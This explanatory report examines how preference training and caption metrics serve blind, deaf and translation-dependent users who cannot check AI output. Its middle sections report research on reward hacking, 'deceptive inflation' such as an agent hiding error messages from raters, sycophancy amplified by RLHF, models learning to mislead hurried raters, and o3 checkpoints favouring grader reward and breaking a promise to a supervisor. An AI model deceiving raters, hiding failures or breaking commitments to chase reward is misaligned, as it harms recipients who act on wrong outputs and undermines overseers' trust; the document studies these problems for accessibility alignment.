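# Aligning AI captions, image descriptions and translations for people who cannot check them

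## Who rates the output and who depends on it

Captions, image descriptions and translations give people access to things they cannot hear, see or read. AI systems now write all three in large quantities. The *recipient* is the person an output is made for, and the *source* is the speech, picture or original text it replaces. Developers train and test these systems on the judgments of *raters*, who may be people or other models. Aligning a system means getting it to do what its recipients need, which is difficult because few people know both whether an output is right and what the recipient needs it for. For example, a rater who can see a picture can check its description, but often doesn't know what a blind recipient will use the description for.

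*Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a report for the American Foundation for the Blind, quotes a blind survey respondent who asked an app how to use a tube of skin medicine and got the instruction to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent caught the mistake because they could feel that they were holding a tube rather than a bottle of pills.

Suppose the app's answer had been to apply the medicine four times a day, instead of the twice a day printed on the label. The person with the tube could not catch this error by touch or by comparing the answer with the label. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind, such as 200 mg for 100 mg. The study followed 20 blind and low-vision (BLV) people who used a vision-language model, which takes images and text and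 answers in text, for two weeks each in late 2024. The person with the tube can ask the app again, but the same model may misread the same photo in the same way. She may remember what the pharmacist told her. She can ask a sighted person, but then the app has saved her very little.

Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video, also has an AI image-description feature called Be My AI. Its help page, *Using Be My AI*, warns, "Do not use Be My AI for scanning medicines, reading dosages". The warning is still needed with newer models. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four recent frontier models on 200 real Indian outpatient prescriptions. All four invented content, and all four read the table of medicines 20 to 29 points worse than the rest of the sheet. Doctors' handwriting is harder to read than a printed label, so these scores don't apply directly to medicine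 packaging, but it is still a bad sign that the models did worst on the medicines.

People differ in how much they can check. The 26 blind people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) used their other senses, compared apps and devices, and chose carefully when to involve a sighted person. One of the 14 Be My AI users in *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) knew her home well enough to tell that the app had described objects beside her dogs that were not there. Some low-vision people can magnify a label, many deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) people hear part of what a speaker says, and a reader of Spanish can pick out the names and numbers in a Portuguese letter. But such checks take time or sacrifice privacy, and they work best in familiar situations, where recipients need the output least. Recipients usually lack a check they can make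 alone, on the spot, on the one detail that matters.

### Three kinds of output

The source of a caption is the soundtrack. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, supplies the words. Some systems now convey more than words. YouTube (2025), for example, has added loudness, sighs, gasps and background noise to captions on English videos. Anyone who hears well can compare a caption with its source, but in practice hearing people mostly contribute their judgment by transcribing what the speakers said. Developers then score the system by how far its text departs from this transcript, called the *reference*.

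Alt text is a short description of a picture on a web page, which a blind reader's software reads aloud. The author of the page can see the picture and could correct the text. But when a blind person photographs her kitchen counter and asks a question about it, perhaps nobody has looked at the photo. Only she knows why she took it, and she cannot see it. The raters in research on such answers are usually sighted.

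People who read both languages can check a translation against the original text. Professional translators do much of the careful rating. They are good at finding errors, but they have the least use for AI translation.

Many people use these tools regularly. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that more than a billion people ask Google for translation help each month, for a total of about a trillion words. Be My Eyes (2026) reports more than a million blind and low-vision users and ten million volunteers across its whole app, not only its AI feature. In the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey, 79% of blind and low-vision respondents used AI descriptions, and about half of those users did so every day. Reading text was by far the most common purpose, at 93%. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents, 61% used AI captions, and 54% of those users did so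 daily.

In the same survey, Hanuschock and Silverman analysed responses from 842 users of AI captions, only 54 of whom were deaf or hard of hearing. The proportion may be different among caption users in general, but a company that improved its captions by tracking clicks and complaints from all its users would learn mostly from people who had the sound on. Translation has a milder version of this problem. According to Yao, about a third of people who use Google Translate on a phone do so to learn or practise a language, so they can often read some of the original.

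### From a judgment to a trained system

*Preference training* is the usual way of turning ratings into behaviour. The developer has the system produce two outputs, A and B, for the same source, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developer builds a *reward model*, a second model that gives any output a score r and aims to score highly whatever raters would choose. A common rule for connecting scores with choices goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

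P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a lead of 3 points gives 95. Fitting the model means adjusting it so that its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If the rater picks A in this example, the penalty is small (−ln 0.73, or 0.31). If she picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and fitting moves the two scores closer together.

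The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every output for a given photo changes none of its predictions. A higher score means that an output is more likely to win a comparison, but no score means that it is true or safe to act on.

Next the developer trains the original system on these scores. The system writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. No person needs to look at these new outputs, which keeps the method cheap. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this method for short descriptions of sound recordings. For each recording, the system writes two captions, one by sampling words at random from its own probabilities and one by always taking the most likely word. The reward model scores both against the audio, so nobody has to write a reference caption, and the scores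 determine how the system changes. The known danger is *reward hacking*, where the system learns to produce outputs that score well without being better, such as very long captions or ones that repeat certain words.

The model behind the first version of Be My AI was trained this way. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* describes fine-tuning towards outputs "preferred by human trainers". In the speech generation system described in the *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), the entire reward comes from a single reward model fitted to human choices with the Bradley–Terry rule. The previous version also had a reward for matching the script, but the developers dropped it because laughs and long pauses caused errors in the speech recogniser that did the matching. This seems reasonable for acted speech, since the listener can hear the result. If a captioning system made the same change, its readers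 would lose the only part of the reward that compared the output with its source.

ASR developers often train without preference data. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (2025), the human feedback is the transcript, and one of the rewards is the negative *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the transcript, with a minus sign in front. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a current recogniser that is also trained by reinforcement learning to transcribe accurately. In this kind of training, a hearing transcriber decides what counts as correct, and viewers are not asked for their preferences.

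Translation systems combine both approaches. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google, 2026) describes training a system with five rewards together. One comes from a model that learned to imitate professional translators, who mark each error in a translation and grade its severity. Another comes from a language model instructed to penalise phrases that no native speaker would write. The translators' marks therefore train a model whose scores help train the translation system, which is then used by people who cannot read the original.

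### What the rater knows and what the rater needs

Whether this chain serves the recipient depends a good deal on who stands at its beginning.

| Rater | Examples | Can judge | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the source, does not share the need | Sighted person with the photo; hearing transcriber; professional translator | Whether the output is true | What the recipient wanted it for |
| Shares the need, cannot know the source | Blind person rating an answer about a photo; deaf viewer rating captions; reader of the target language only | Whether the output is useful and easy to take in | Errors that sound plausible |
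| Has neither | Sighted person rating an answer without the photo; hearing person rating captions with the sound off | Whether the text reads well | Both the errors and the need |

A *proxy rater*, someone who judges on behalf of recipients without being one, belongs in the top or the bottom row. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) comes close to covering the whole table in one experiment. In it, 20 blind or low-vision (BLV) people and 20 sighted people ranked and rated answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. Two AI models and experienced human describers had written the answers. Some sighted raters saw the photo and some did not. The researchers could offer BLV raters only a crowd worker's short description of the photo, which is itself a sighted person's account.

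Sighted raters with the photo scored *correctness*, while everyone else had to score *plausibility*, meaning how likely the answer was to be correct. Those with the photo marked one model, Gemini, well down for false information. The blind and low-vision (BLV) raters found the answers from all three sources plausible, at 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models are now old, but their age does not explain the gap. A rater without the original can penalise an error only when something else reveals it. One participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould and was told it did not. The participant gave the answer a low trust score only because a friend standing nearby could see the mould.

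Huh and colleagues found that sighted raters who can't see the picture, as in the bottom row, are a poor substitute for blind raters. Hiding the picture doesn't give a sighted person a blind person's needs. BLV raters were more likely than sighted ones to believe wrong answers, and less patient with details nobody had asked for.

### Truth, relevance and ease

In the question "which output is better?", "better" can mean truer, more relevant or easier to take in. An output is *true* if it agrees with the source and *relevant* if it contains what the recipient needs for her purpose. Its *ease* depends on its length, order, wording and, for captions, pace.

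An accurate output can still leave out what the user needs. Xie and colleagues discuss a photo of eggs in a frying pan that a user had sent to Be My AI. It described the eggs and their surroundings accurately and thoroughly, but the user wanted to know whether any shell had fallen in, and had to ask. In the experiment by Huh and colleagues, BLV raters complained of answers that described a shirt's surroundings when the question was about its colour. Recipients will also sometimes trade one quality for another. A DHH respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey would accept captions that appear more slowly if they were more accurate, a choice that a hearing rater with a transcript has no reason to consider.

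Raters need access to the source to judge truth. Relevance and ease depend on the recipient, so raters who aren't recipients have to guess at them. A single choice between A and B combines all three judgments. Suppose A describes a medicine bottle in one short, clear sentence but gives the wrong dose, and B is a long description with the right dose at the end. A blind rater reasonably picks A because she can't check the dose. A sighted rater who can see the label picks B and doesn't notice how long a screen reader takes to reach the dose. The reward model receives only their choices, without the reasons, so it can learn to reward a clear description with the wrong dose, or one with the right dose that the recipient may give up on before she reaches it.

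Separate scores help a little, as long as they are not combined again. TranslateGemma's training uses separate rewards for errors and for naturalness, but then combines them. When professional translators tested the largest model in ten language pairs, most pairs improved, but Japanese to English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4 on a scale where lower is better. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* attributes this to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error had become less of a problem. Someone who reads only English would get a text that is better in most respects but has the wrong names in it.

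## What preference training learns when the rater misses something

A blind rater can reasonably prefer a clear description with the wrong dose, because she can judge only the text, and clear, confident answers are often right. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens to a system trained on many such judgments. They had in mind AI agents that do part of their work, such as installing software, out of the rater's sight, but the mathematics applies to anyone who rates an output without seeing everything it depends on.

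### Believed value and true value

The model begins with what actually happened, called the *state* s. For a label reading, s contains both the photo and the system's answer. The rater doesn't see s. She sees an *observation* o, here just the answer. From o she forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each situation that could lie behind the answer. Perhaps the label really reads 200 mg, or perhaps it reads 100 mg and the system got it wrong. Each situation has a value G(s), called its *return*. Her score for the answer is the average return, weighted by her belief:

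G_obs(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

When the rater compares two answers, she chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, applied to the returns she believes they have, G_obs, rather than their true returns, G. The developer fits the reward model as if she had seen everything, so given enough comparisons, it reproduces G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Training then increases J_obs, the average of G_obs over the system's outputs, but the recipient needs a high J, the average of G.

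Suppose a correct label reading is worth 1 to the recipient, and a wrong one is worth −5 because she may act on it. Abstention, where the system tells her it can't read the label, is worth 0. (These payoffs are invented.) The rater cannot see the label and believes that confident readings are right 90% of the time. To her, a confident reading is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

which beats abstention. If the readings are really right only 60% of the time, their true value is

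0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

With these payoffs, the system should answer only if it is right more than five-sixths (about 83%) of the time. The rater believes its accuracy is above that threshold, but it is actually well below. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks the reading over abstention about 60% of the time, while a rater who knew the true accuracy would pick it about 20% of the time.

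A 60–40 preference sounds mild, but training can turn it into a near certainty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with human raters.) In the standard idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the label reader originally answers half the time, abstains half the time, and cannot tell its good readings from its bad ones:

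| Strength β | Share of confident readings | Average value the rater believes | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 50% | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.24 | −0.84 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.35 | −1.23 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.39 | −1.37 |

In every row, the developer's score improves and the recipient is worse off. Right and wrong readings both earn 0.4, so this rater can only teach the system to stop abstaining, and the readings don't get any more accurate.

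### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call the excess when the rater scores an output too high her *overestimation error*, and the shortfall when she scores it too low her *underestimation error*. In the example, she overrates each wrong reading by 5.4 points and underrates each right one by 0.6. Averaged over all readings, her overestimation error is 2.16 points and her underestimation error is 0.36. The difference, 1.8, is the gap between the average score she believes, 0.4, and the true average, −1.4.

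A system shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference system, if its average overestimation error and its believed value are both higher. The label reader that always answers fits this definition when compared with one that always abstains, because its overestimation error is 2.16 rather than 0 and its believed value is 0.4 rather than 0. The definition does not require intent to deceive. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that installs software can send error messages where the user won't see them. If the rater puts too much trust in a log that shows no errors, training teaches the agent to hide its failures.

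*Overjustification* occurs when a system reduces the rater's average underestimation error but also lowers the true value of its work. The rater gets a more accurate picture of the work, but providing it does more harm than good. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The label reader can fail in this way too. Suppose a new version reads every label correctly, but the rater remembers the old one and believes that plain readings are right 80% of the time. She scores a plain reading at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, below abstention. A longer answer that recites every line of the label leaves her certain that it is right, but she deducts 0.3 for the extra listening time and scores it at 0.7. Training therefore produces the longer answer, although the plain reading was worth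 1. She had no other way to be sure of the dose, although she was right to dislike the extra length.

According to the paper's theorem, a system that is best by believed value (J_obs) but not by true value (J) must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with one that is best by true value but not by believed value. The first system has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so its gap J_obs − J is larger. This gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the first system must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with a higher believed value is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true value is overjustification.

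The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. It also assumes one rater with fixed values, who averages correctly over her beliefs and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule. Finally, it assumes enough comparisons to learn her scores exactly. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't behave like this, but expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which could be tiny.

 

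The problem described by the theorem also does not arise if the rater's beliefs are accurate. If she knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, believed and true value would be the same. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and for a complex software agent it is. For a label reader, though, a single accuracy figure would help a lot. A sighted person could check a few hundred readings and tell the rater that 60% are right, and she would then prefer that the system abstain. Someone would have to repeat the check whenever training changed the system, and a single average would still not show how accuracy differs between a flat box and a curved bottle.

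### A rater with the right facts and the wrong needs

A sighted rater with the photo avoids these mistakes about accuracy, but can still mislead training by rewarding detail the user didn't ask for. Suppose a blind person asks how often to apply a cream. Output A is "Twice a day." Output B correctly describes the tube, its colours, the maker and the ingredients, and ends with "twice a day". The rater checks both against the photo, finds no errors, and gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 1.5 for its extra detail.

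A is also worth 1 to the recipient. Everything she hears from B is true, but her screen reader takes a long time to read it. If she gives up before the end 60% of the time, B is worth only 0.4 to her. The rater picks B about 62 times in 100, so the reward model scores it 0.5 higher than A, and strong training makes the model produce B almost every time. The recipient loses 0.6 points on each question.

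The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the rater's values are right. Here the rater's beliefs are correct, so showing her more of the source would change nothing, and an accuracy audit would find no problem. The payoffs are again invented, but their direction is realistic, because in the experiment by Huh and colleagues, blind and low-vision raters were less patient than sighted raters with unrequested details.

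The recipient can report that an output is too long, because she knows what she asked and when she stopped listening. But she can't report a wrong dose that she has no reason to doubt, so asking recipients for feedback will produce far more complaints about length than about errors.

### Evidence from trained models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how preference training affects raters with limited time. They hired 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the programs on their own test cases. The raters saw outputs from before and after preference training, without knowing which was which.

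Training raised the raters' approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved their correctness. The *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as right, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for question answering with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Raters used the full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, so less effort doesn't explain the increase. Both versions of the model produced made-up evidence for wrong answers, but the trained version's was more convincing.

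These numbers need a large caveat. In their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report from the study's code that the reward models in the question-answering task never received the passage. The model in training received only the beginning, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. They reran one of the three setups with a newer model, the full passage for both models, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

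So the experiment is weak evidence about hurried raters. But the fault in the code is relevant to captions and descriptions, because a reward model that is never given the passage is in much the same position as one trained to score image descriptions without the photo. When Chandna and colleagues put the missing text back into their new setup, accuracy rose a great deal. When they withheld it again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as it had in the original setup. The comparison with image description is imperfect, because a vision-language model is given the photo and only the rater may lack it. Still, it suggests that the easiest improvement is to give the source to whatever does the scoring.

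Shapira and colleagues provide newer evidence that biased choices can lead to biased behaviour. They study *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, and prove that light training increases it if answers that agree earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments, and behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the rest, so a developer who compares only average rewards could be misled.

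In all these cases, the system learns whatever the ratings reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, asked whether models also learn to act on what they believe their *grader*, the process that scores their outputs, rewards. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. If each copy then writes in the style its own documents describe as rewarded, the model is putting the grader's reward ahead of the users' preferences.

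The researchers applied this test to four successive stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users or against the company's leadership. When the documents set users against leadership, the results changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others.

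Another test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues report that a late-stage version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leadership that wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they described the reverse. An early-stage version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

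These were coding tasks with automatic graders, run on versions of o3 that the company had not trained for safety, so the results are only suggestive for captions or image descriptions. But they point to a problem that better ratings might not solve. A model that behaves well because its output seems likely to be checked may behave differently when it doesn't, and usually nobody checks the description a blind person gets when she photographs her kitchen counter.

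### Correcting for what the rater missed

One proposed remedy is to model what the rater could see and what she believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of raters watching a video of a simulated robot hand. The hand was in front of a ball, but some raters thought it was holding the ball and approved. A developer who knows what those raters believed can count their approval in favour of holding the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

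In the label example, suppose the developer knows that the rater believes confident readings are right 90% of the time. Her choices show that she values a confident reading at 0.4 more than abstention. Writing a for the value of a right reading and b for that of a wrong one, the developer can conclude that

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.4

The invented payoffs, a = 1 and b = −5, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. At the true accuracy of 60%, answering is worth −1.4 under the first pair and 0.1 under the second, so the developer still can't tell whether the system should answer. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*, and more ratings of the same kind don't reduce it.

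A different kind of rating can determine a and b. Suppose the rater believes that hedged readings ("it looks like 200 mg, but the photo is blurred") are right 60% of the time, and her choices put their value at −1.4. This gives a second equation, 0.6a + 0.4b = −1.4, and only a = 1 and b = −5 fit both. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about different outputs vary enough to separate everything she cares about.

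In four small simulated tasks, Lang and colleagues found that training with the correct belief model reached the truly best behaviour three times, once by luck, while ordinary training never did. Real beliefs are much harder to specify and differ between raters. Lang and Forré propose using large AI models to represent them, but have not tested this. Another difficulty is specific to recipients who cannot check. The theory assumes that the learning system has access to the full state, as an agent that hides an error message does, but a system that misreads a label does not. Even with perfect values for right and wrong readings, someone would still have to find out which readings are wrong.

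Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to belief models because they must be specified by hand. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, they instead train a second model to look for deception in the full record of what the system did. If the system was reading a label, that record would have to include the photo, which the second model could also misread.

Another remedy is to collect ratings after the rater knows the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on ratings from simulated customers. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. The researchers then had 200 people ask the chatbots about products whose features they could not see.

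Right after the conversation, people rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the score for the version trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other version's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the version trained on immediate ratings and 23% for the other. Their average true values were −0.16 and 0.43 respectively, on a scale where an unsuitable purchase counts as −1 and no purchase as 0.

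The study also shows that the method does not work for people who decided not to buy. They received no further information, so their second rating could not reflect anything they had missed. Many recipients of captions, descriptions and translations also receive no further information. The diary participant who asked about mould on a piece of cheese learned of the error only because a friend was nearby.

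The label example shows how much this matters. Suppose the recipient eventually discovers a share q of the wrong readings, and rates the others as if they were right. The average rating of a confident reading is then

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × [q × (−5) + (1 − q) × 1] = 1 − 2.4q

If she discovers every error, this gives the true value, −1.4. If she discovers none, it gives 1, which is higher than the 0.4 she would have given before acting on the reading, because she then allowed for a 10% chance of error and now knows of none. Training favours abstention only if she discovers more than 42% of the errors. If she discovers fewer than 25%, her ratings in hindsight favour confident readings more strongly than her initial ratings would have.

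Simulating the consequences of an answer avoids waiting for the real ones, but the simulator needs accurate facts. The shopping experiment had a table of every product's real features. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can make mistakes without rewarding the chatbot for distorting its answers, as long as those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. That condition is hard to meet when the same model reads a medicine label and then simulates the outcome. If it misreads the dose, it will probably simulate a patient taking the correct dose. Someone who can see the label would first have to supply the right reading for the photos used in training.

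## Caption scores and the ratings of deaf viewers

Developers can usually check captions against a hearing person's transcript. This reveals errors that a deaf viewer would have no reason to suspect, such as a missing "not". But someone still has to turn the errors into a score, and the score may not show how much harm each error does.

### Three ways to count errors

Word error rate (WER) is the simplest metric and the cheapest to calculate:

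WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words, and N is the number of words spoken. Take the ten-word sentence "do not take this medicine with milk or fruit juice". If the caption omits "not", D is 1 and the WER is 10%. If the caption has "the medicine" instead of "this medicine", S is 1 and the WER is also 10%. The second error is harmless, but with the first, the viewer reads an instruction to take the medicine with the drinks she should avoid.

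WER can also be high when nothing important is wrong. Romero-Fresco and Martinez (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Live Subtitling*, describe a speaker who rambles for 25 words, with plenty of "you know" and "kind of". The captioner shortens this to "You have to try to put out a good performance. It's a stepping stone." The viewer loses very little, but eleven words are missing and one is different, so the WER is 48%.

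Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, designed a metric called ACE to reflect how much each error matters to deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) readers. If the system writes e where the speaker said w, the impact of the error is

I(e) = 0.65 × E(w) + 0.35 × D(w, e)

E(w) measures how hard it is to guess the right word from the words around it, and D(w, e) measures how far apart the two words are in meaning. The weight of 0.65 comes from an earlier experiment in which 30 DHH people answered questions about passages containing recognition errors. The score for a sentence of N words with n errors is

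ACE = largest I(e) / (log N − log n)

so one bad error can spoil a sentence. One of the paper's examples has two captions for the same 20-word sentence, both with a WER of 25%. The first turns "lead recruiter" into "relief worker" and "teams" into "chains", and gets an ACE score of 0.65. The second only drops short words such as "on" and "to", and gets 0.28, where lower is better.

ACE handles the lost "not" less well. A missing word has no replacement to compare it with, so the formula sets D at 0.05 per letter. That gives 0.15 for "not" and 0.40 for "medicine", though losing "not" reverses the advice. A successor, ACE2, also combines word importance with change of meaning, but estimates importance with a neural language model. For a clip with several sentences, researchers average the sentence scores, so a single ruined sentence has less effect on the result.

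NER relies on trained people, who compare the captions with the original programme:

NER = (N − E − R) / N × 100

According to GALMA, the research group behind the model, N is the number of words in the respoken text, which is the captioner's version rather than the speaker's. E stands for *edition errors*, where the captioner cut or rephrased something and damaged the meaning. R stands for *recognition errors*, where the software or the captioner got a word wrong. A minor error, such as "For people are still missing" instead of "Four people", counts 0.25. A standard error, which loses information or produces nonsense, counts 0.5. A serious error, which gives the viewer false information, counts 1. Romero-Fresco and Martinez's example is "He never talks dirty" instead of "He never talks to Rudy". These weights reflect comments from viewers, including one who said caption errors "are not errors,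 but lies".

NER does distinguish between the two errors in the medicine sentence. Losing "not" is a serious error in a caption that now has nine words, so the score is (9 − 1)/9, or 88.9%. Writing "the" for "this" is a minor error at most, and that ten-word caption scores 97.5% or higher. But evaluators score whole programmes or long extracts. If the sentence missing "not" is part of a 200-word caption with no other errors, the score is (200 − 1)/200, or 99.5%. Regulators in Canada and elsewhere have adopted a pass mark of 98%. With three more serious errors, the 200-word caption would score exactly 98% and still pass. A caption of the same length with 17 minor errors and no serious ones would score 97.9% and fail. Two hundred words is little more than a minute of fast television speech, and four false statements in that time could mislead somebody badly.

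Real captions show a similar effect. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno) reports a 2020 comparison in which stenographers and automatic speech recognition (ASR) each captioned the same half-hour of material twice. The stenographers' average score was 99.1 and ASR's was 96.3. ASR made 1,295 errors and the stenographers made 307, but only about 1% of ASR's errors were serious, compared with 4% of the stenographers'. Each therefore made roughly a dozen serious errors, and nearly all of the difference in score came from smaller mistakes, many of them in punctuation. The following year, on other programmes, ASR made far more serious errors than people did, about 18 against 2 in half an hour. (The counts of serious errors are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.) A viewer who worries mainly about false information would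 need a separate count of serious errors.

### Seventy clips and four kinds of caption

In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) tested all three metrics against the opinions of caption users. The researchers work at Gallaudet University, and all but one identify as deaf or hard of hearing. They recorded 70 clips of live American television, covering news, finance, sport, talk shows and game shows, and prepared four versions of each. Two versions had the broadcaster's captions, one with the original delay and the other synchronised with the sound. The other two had captions from a commercial ASR system, one synchronised and the other about two seconds late. Broadcasters don't disclose how they make their captions, but people probably produced most of those in the study.

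The 216 participants used captions regularly, and all but about 28 were deaf or hard of hearing. Each watched 16 clips, and 86 of them came back to watch another 16, for a total of 4,832 rated viewings. After each clip, they rated the quality of the captions and how much of the content they had understood, both from 1 to 7. They could turn the sound on or off and change the size, colour and position of the text.

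| Captions | Delay | Average quality | Average understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | None | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| TV | As broadcast, typically 7–12 seconds | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| ASR | None | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| ASR | About 2 seconds | 4.81 | 5.49 |

Viewers rated the synchronised TV and ASR captions almost the same, but the ASR captions had a far better average WER, at 17.2% against 33.8%. They also scored better on ACE2, at 0.52 against 0.67. The TV captions scored slightly better on NER, at 95.28 against 94.34, but only 11 of the 70 TV versions and 4 of the 70 ASR versions passed.

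The TV captions had twice the WER of the ASR captions, but this made little difference to viewers. Many of the "errors" in the TV captions may have been harmless editing. Viewers also may not have known what they were missing, since the evaluators often found that TV captions had dropped whole stretches of speech. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. However, the NER evaluators could hear the programmes and still scored the TV captions slightly higher, which suggests that editing explains at least part of the result. In one news clip, the TV and ASR captions had almost the same WER, 26.6% and 27.9%, but the TV captions passed NER with 98.85 and the ASR captions failed with 93.07.

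Thompson and colleagues then tested how well each metric matched viewers' judgements by correlating each clip's score with its average quality rating, using the synchronised versions. For WER, the correlation was −0.69 with TV captions and −0.39 with ASR captions, where −1 would be a perfect linear fall in ratings as errors rose and 0 would be no linear relation. Squaring these figures shows that WER accounts for about 47% of the variation in average ratings between TV clips, but only 15% between ASR clips. The other metrics did no better. NER's correlation fell from 0.65 for TV to 0.38 for ASR, and ACE2's weakened from −0.63 to −0.29, although it was designed for ASR.

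The ASR captions had a narrower range of word error rates, which could explain part of the drop, because a narrower range tends to weaken a correlation. But this can't explain the result for NER, because NER scores varied slightly more among ASR captions than among TV captions. A more worrying explanation is that viewers notice gaps and gibberish more easily than a wrong word that fits the sentence. If ASR makes more of these less noticeable errors, its accuracy would affect ratings less. The study didn't test this. It also used only one ASR supplier, and its participants were better educated than the general population. 87% of them described their English as highly proficient.

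Viewers cared about more than accuracy. Sports captions got low ratings although their metric scores were no worse than those for talk shows and game shows. None of the three metrics accounts for when the words appear, and WER and ACE2 also exclude punctuation, speaker names and sounds such as laughter.

### The cost of delay

Showing the TV captions with their original delay, which averaged 8.5 seconds, lowered their quality rating by 1.43 points. The two-second delay lowered the rating of the ASR captions by 0.39 points. Both drops were somewhat less than 0.2 points per second of delay, and among the TV clips, longer delays generally went with larger drops. Viewers rated the delayed TV captions more than a point below the delayed ASR captions, although they had rated the same texts almost equally when they were synchronised.

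Several participants said they minded delay more than mistakes. One wrote, "I would rather have incomplete captions in sync with the spoken words". Another described seeing people cheer, trying to work out why, and forgetting the rest of what the speakers had said. The DHH respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey who would accept slower captions for better accuracy made the opposite choice.

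A perfect transcript that arrives ten seconds late has a WER of zero. Training a live captioning system on WER alone therefore doesn't reward speed, and may even train the system to wait for more of the sentence before outputting a word. Thompson and colleagues call delay the "low-hanging fruit" for regulators. Delay is also easy for developers to measure, and unlike a wrong word, many DHH viewers can notice it themselves when the text doesn't match the lips, reactions and pictures on screen.

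### Deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing raters

Deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing participants gave similar ratings on average but objected to different things. Hard-of-hearing participants minded delay most, rating delayed TV captions about two points below synchronised ones. Hearing participants also minded delay more than deaf participants did. Both groups were more likely than deaf participants to have the sound on, so they had to reconcile what they heard with captions that lagged several seconds behind. Both groups also favoured ASR over TV captions more than deaf participants did.

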